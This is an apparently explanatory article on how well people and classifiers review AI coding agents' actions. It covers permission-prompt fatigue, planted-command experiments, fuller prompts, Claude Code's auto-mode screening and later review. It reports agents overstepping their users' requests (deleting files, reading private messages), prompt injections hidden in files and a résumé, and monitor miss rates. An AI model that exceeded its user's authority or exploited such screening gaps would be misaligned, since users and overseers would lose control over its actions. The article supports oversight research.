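| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Of the two reviewers with a 97% approval rate, one has a detection rate of 100% and the other has a detection rate of 0%. The reviewer who makes no mistakes has a higher approval rate than both.

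Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they read some requests. But users have many reasons to reject a plan, such as disliking the approach, and few to reject a routine test command, so they would reject plans more often even if they read both with equal care.

Developers' own accounts are better evidence of inattention. In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. So did 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Approving without close review was more common among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents (70%) than among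 those who didn't (43%). But a survey can't show how many of the approved actions were harmful.

### Planting bad requests

Researchers can measure a person's detection rate by planting errors, as they do for model judges. Anthropic had a research vendor do this with 1,053 paid testers working on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command, but approving it would not run anything dangerous. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

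The testers refused only six commands that auto mode would have allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may explain the drop, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor randomized when the command appeared, so testers who reached it late may have differed from the others. Testers might also have been more careful in their own projects, where their own work was at risk, although knowing that someone was evaluating them could also have made them more careful in the study.

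Two other experiments found much higher detection rates. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

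| Experiment | Bad requests | Bad requests refused | Acceptable requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session | 14% | Not reported |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 60% | 6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 6 of 12 | 45% | 8% |
| Hossain and colleagues, summary of consequences | 6 of 12 | 76% | 14% |

People may pay more attention when bad requests are common, which would explain much of the gap. The tasks differed too, and Hossain and colleagues' volunteers had no other work to do. Anthropic's test comes closest to everyday use, where dangerous requests are rare and the user is trying to finish something else.

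The detection rate also depends on which requests count as bad. One of the seven actions in Yan's experiment was calling the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of 34 people approved. Nobody had asked for the call, but many users would welcome it. Excluding that action raises the detection rate from 60% to about 68%.

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) planted deceptions in an agent's work rather than in its permission requests. In one of their nine scenarios, a hidden note in a résumé led a recruitment agent to favour that candidate. Only 8.6% of the 303 participants noticed that anything was wrong. The paper attributes this partly to automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system's output too much and check it too little. Like someone answering permission prompts in Claude Code, the participants had delegated a task and wanted it finished.

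A better test of permission prompts would insert an occasional request to run a dangerous command while developers worked on their own projects. The developers would have consented to the test, and the command would be disabled. The test would also count how often developers refused ordinary requests.

### Fewer prompts or fuller ones

If people tire of prompts, a system could ask only about actions that the agent can't undo or that affect something outside the user's computer. Such actions appear to be rare. In a sample of almost a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, 0.8% appeared irreversible.

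Yan's experiment suggests that showing fewer prompts may not be enough to stop people from approving bad requests. For one group, a model allowed eight of the 18 actions and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the task. People in this group approved those seven actions 46% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that was asked about every action. But with only 18 actions, the experiment couldn't show whether fewer prompts would help over a long working day.

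Yan's third group set standing rules before the day began, choosing to allow, ask about or forbid each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. This group stopped only about 40% of the bad actions. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the bad actions that came up. Yan recruited part of this group later, so the comparison is not fully randomised.

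People may give even less thought to the rules they save while working. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a lasting preference. By June 2026, nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands in advance. Anthropic considers many of these rules almost as broad as allowing every command.

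Another approach is to show the user what a command would do to their files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 31 of them, the prompt had shown the user the command but not its effect on the files. A command that runs a script can look routine, yet approving it allows everything in the script. Claude Code shows the exact command, but that would not prevent this problem.

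Hossain and colleagues tested how much information a permission prompt needs. In their example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and file name both look fine, so only someone who knows what went into the file can see the problem. Across all scenarios, people approved 55% of bad requests when the prompt gave a short description, 43% when it gave the exact details of the action, and 33% when it gave a full log and the user's original instruction. When the prompt also stated the action's combined effect, they approved 24%.

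Most of the improvement came from giving people the evidence. With only 20 people per version, the further gain from summarising the consequences could be chance. When problems depended on several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 bad requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the summary. A wrong summary could also make people confident in a bad decision, but the experiment didn't test this.

Fuller prompts take longer to read. The median decision took 16 seconds with the short description and 33 with the summary. At 100 prompts a day, the extra reading would take about 28 minutes, and people might start skipping it. Fuller prompts are therefore more practical for the few actions that matter most.

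### Letting a model screen actions

Auto mode avoids fatigue by having a model make most of the decisions. Ordinary code first allows actions that are clearly safe, such as reading files in the project. A classifier reviews most of the rest before they run. Its input includes the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, which could otherwise lead it to a bad decision. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries another approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the user.

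Anthropic tested an early version of the classifier on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%. The 52 cases are a harder and more realistic test than the clearly dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers.

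If one action in 200 were harmful, the classifier would stop about 41 of the 50 harmful actions in every 10,000 and block about 40 harmless ones, so roughly half of its blocks would be mistaken. A person who saw that many false alarms might stop taking them seriously, but after a false alarm the agent usually only has to try again.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. With a request to "clean up old branches", for example, it is unclear whether the agent may delete the copies on a shared server. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) found that LLM-based checkers distinguished permitted from forbidden actions better when the request stated its limits. Users can therefore make screening more accurate by stating limits,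 but they have to foresee what the agent might do.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions.

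In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, software developer Willison (2026) accepts that screening is better than constant approval but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run. Willison also wants more independent confirmation that auto mode resists instructions hidden in web pages and files. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so there was almost nothing for it to prevent.

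Some screening doesn't need a model. Hossain and colleagues' monitor records which data went into each file and compares the effect of an action with the user's instructions. Without the monitor, a small agent did something forbidden in 52 of 120 runs with planted attacks. With it, the number fell to 6. In 120 harmless runs, the monitor reduced completed tasks from 104 to 100. But it relies on a complete record of what the agent did. When part of the record was missing, the agent completed only 77% of the harmless tasks.

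Anthropic advises users to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to production systems by hand. It says replacing careful manual approval with auto mode is arguably a step backwards, although its experiment suggests few people review that carefully.

### Reviewing the work afterwards

Claude Code can also edit files without asking and leave the user to review the changes later. The user then sees the whole change, which is easier to judge than a series of separate edits. They can undo it if the project keeps earlier versions. This mode lets the agent delete files in the working folder too, so a file with no other copy may be lost before the review.

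Reviewing an agent's work later also takes effort. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 59% of developers found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they hadn't written. Some actions leave no trace in the code. If an agent reads a password file and sends its contents to another server, comparing the old and new versions of the project won't show it. A log would, but only 20% of the developers said they logged or audited what their agents did.
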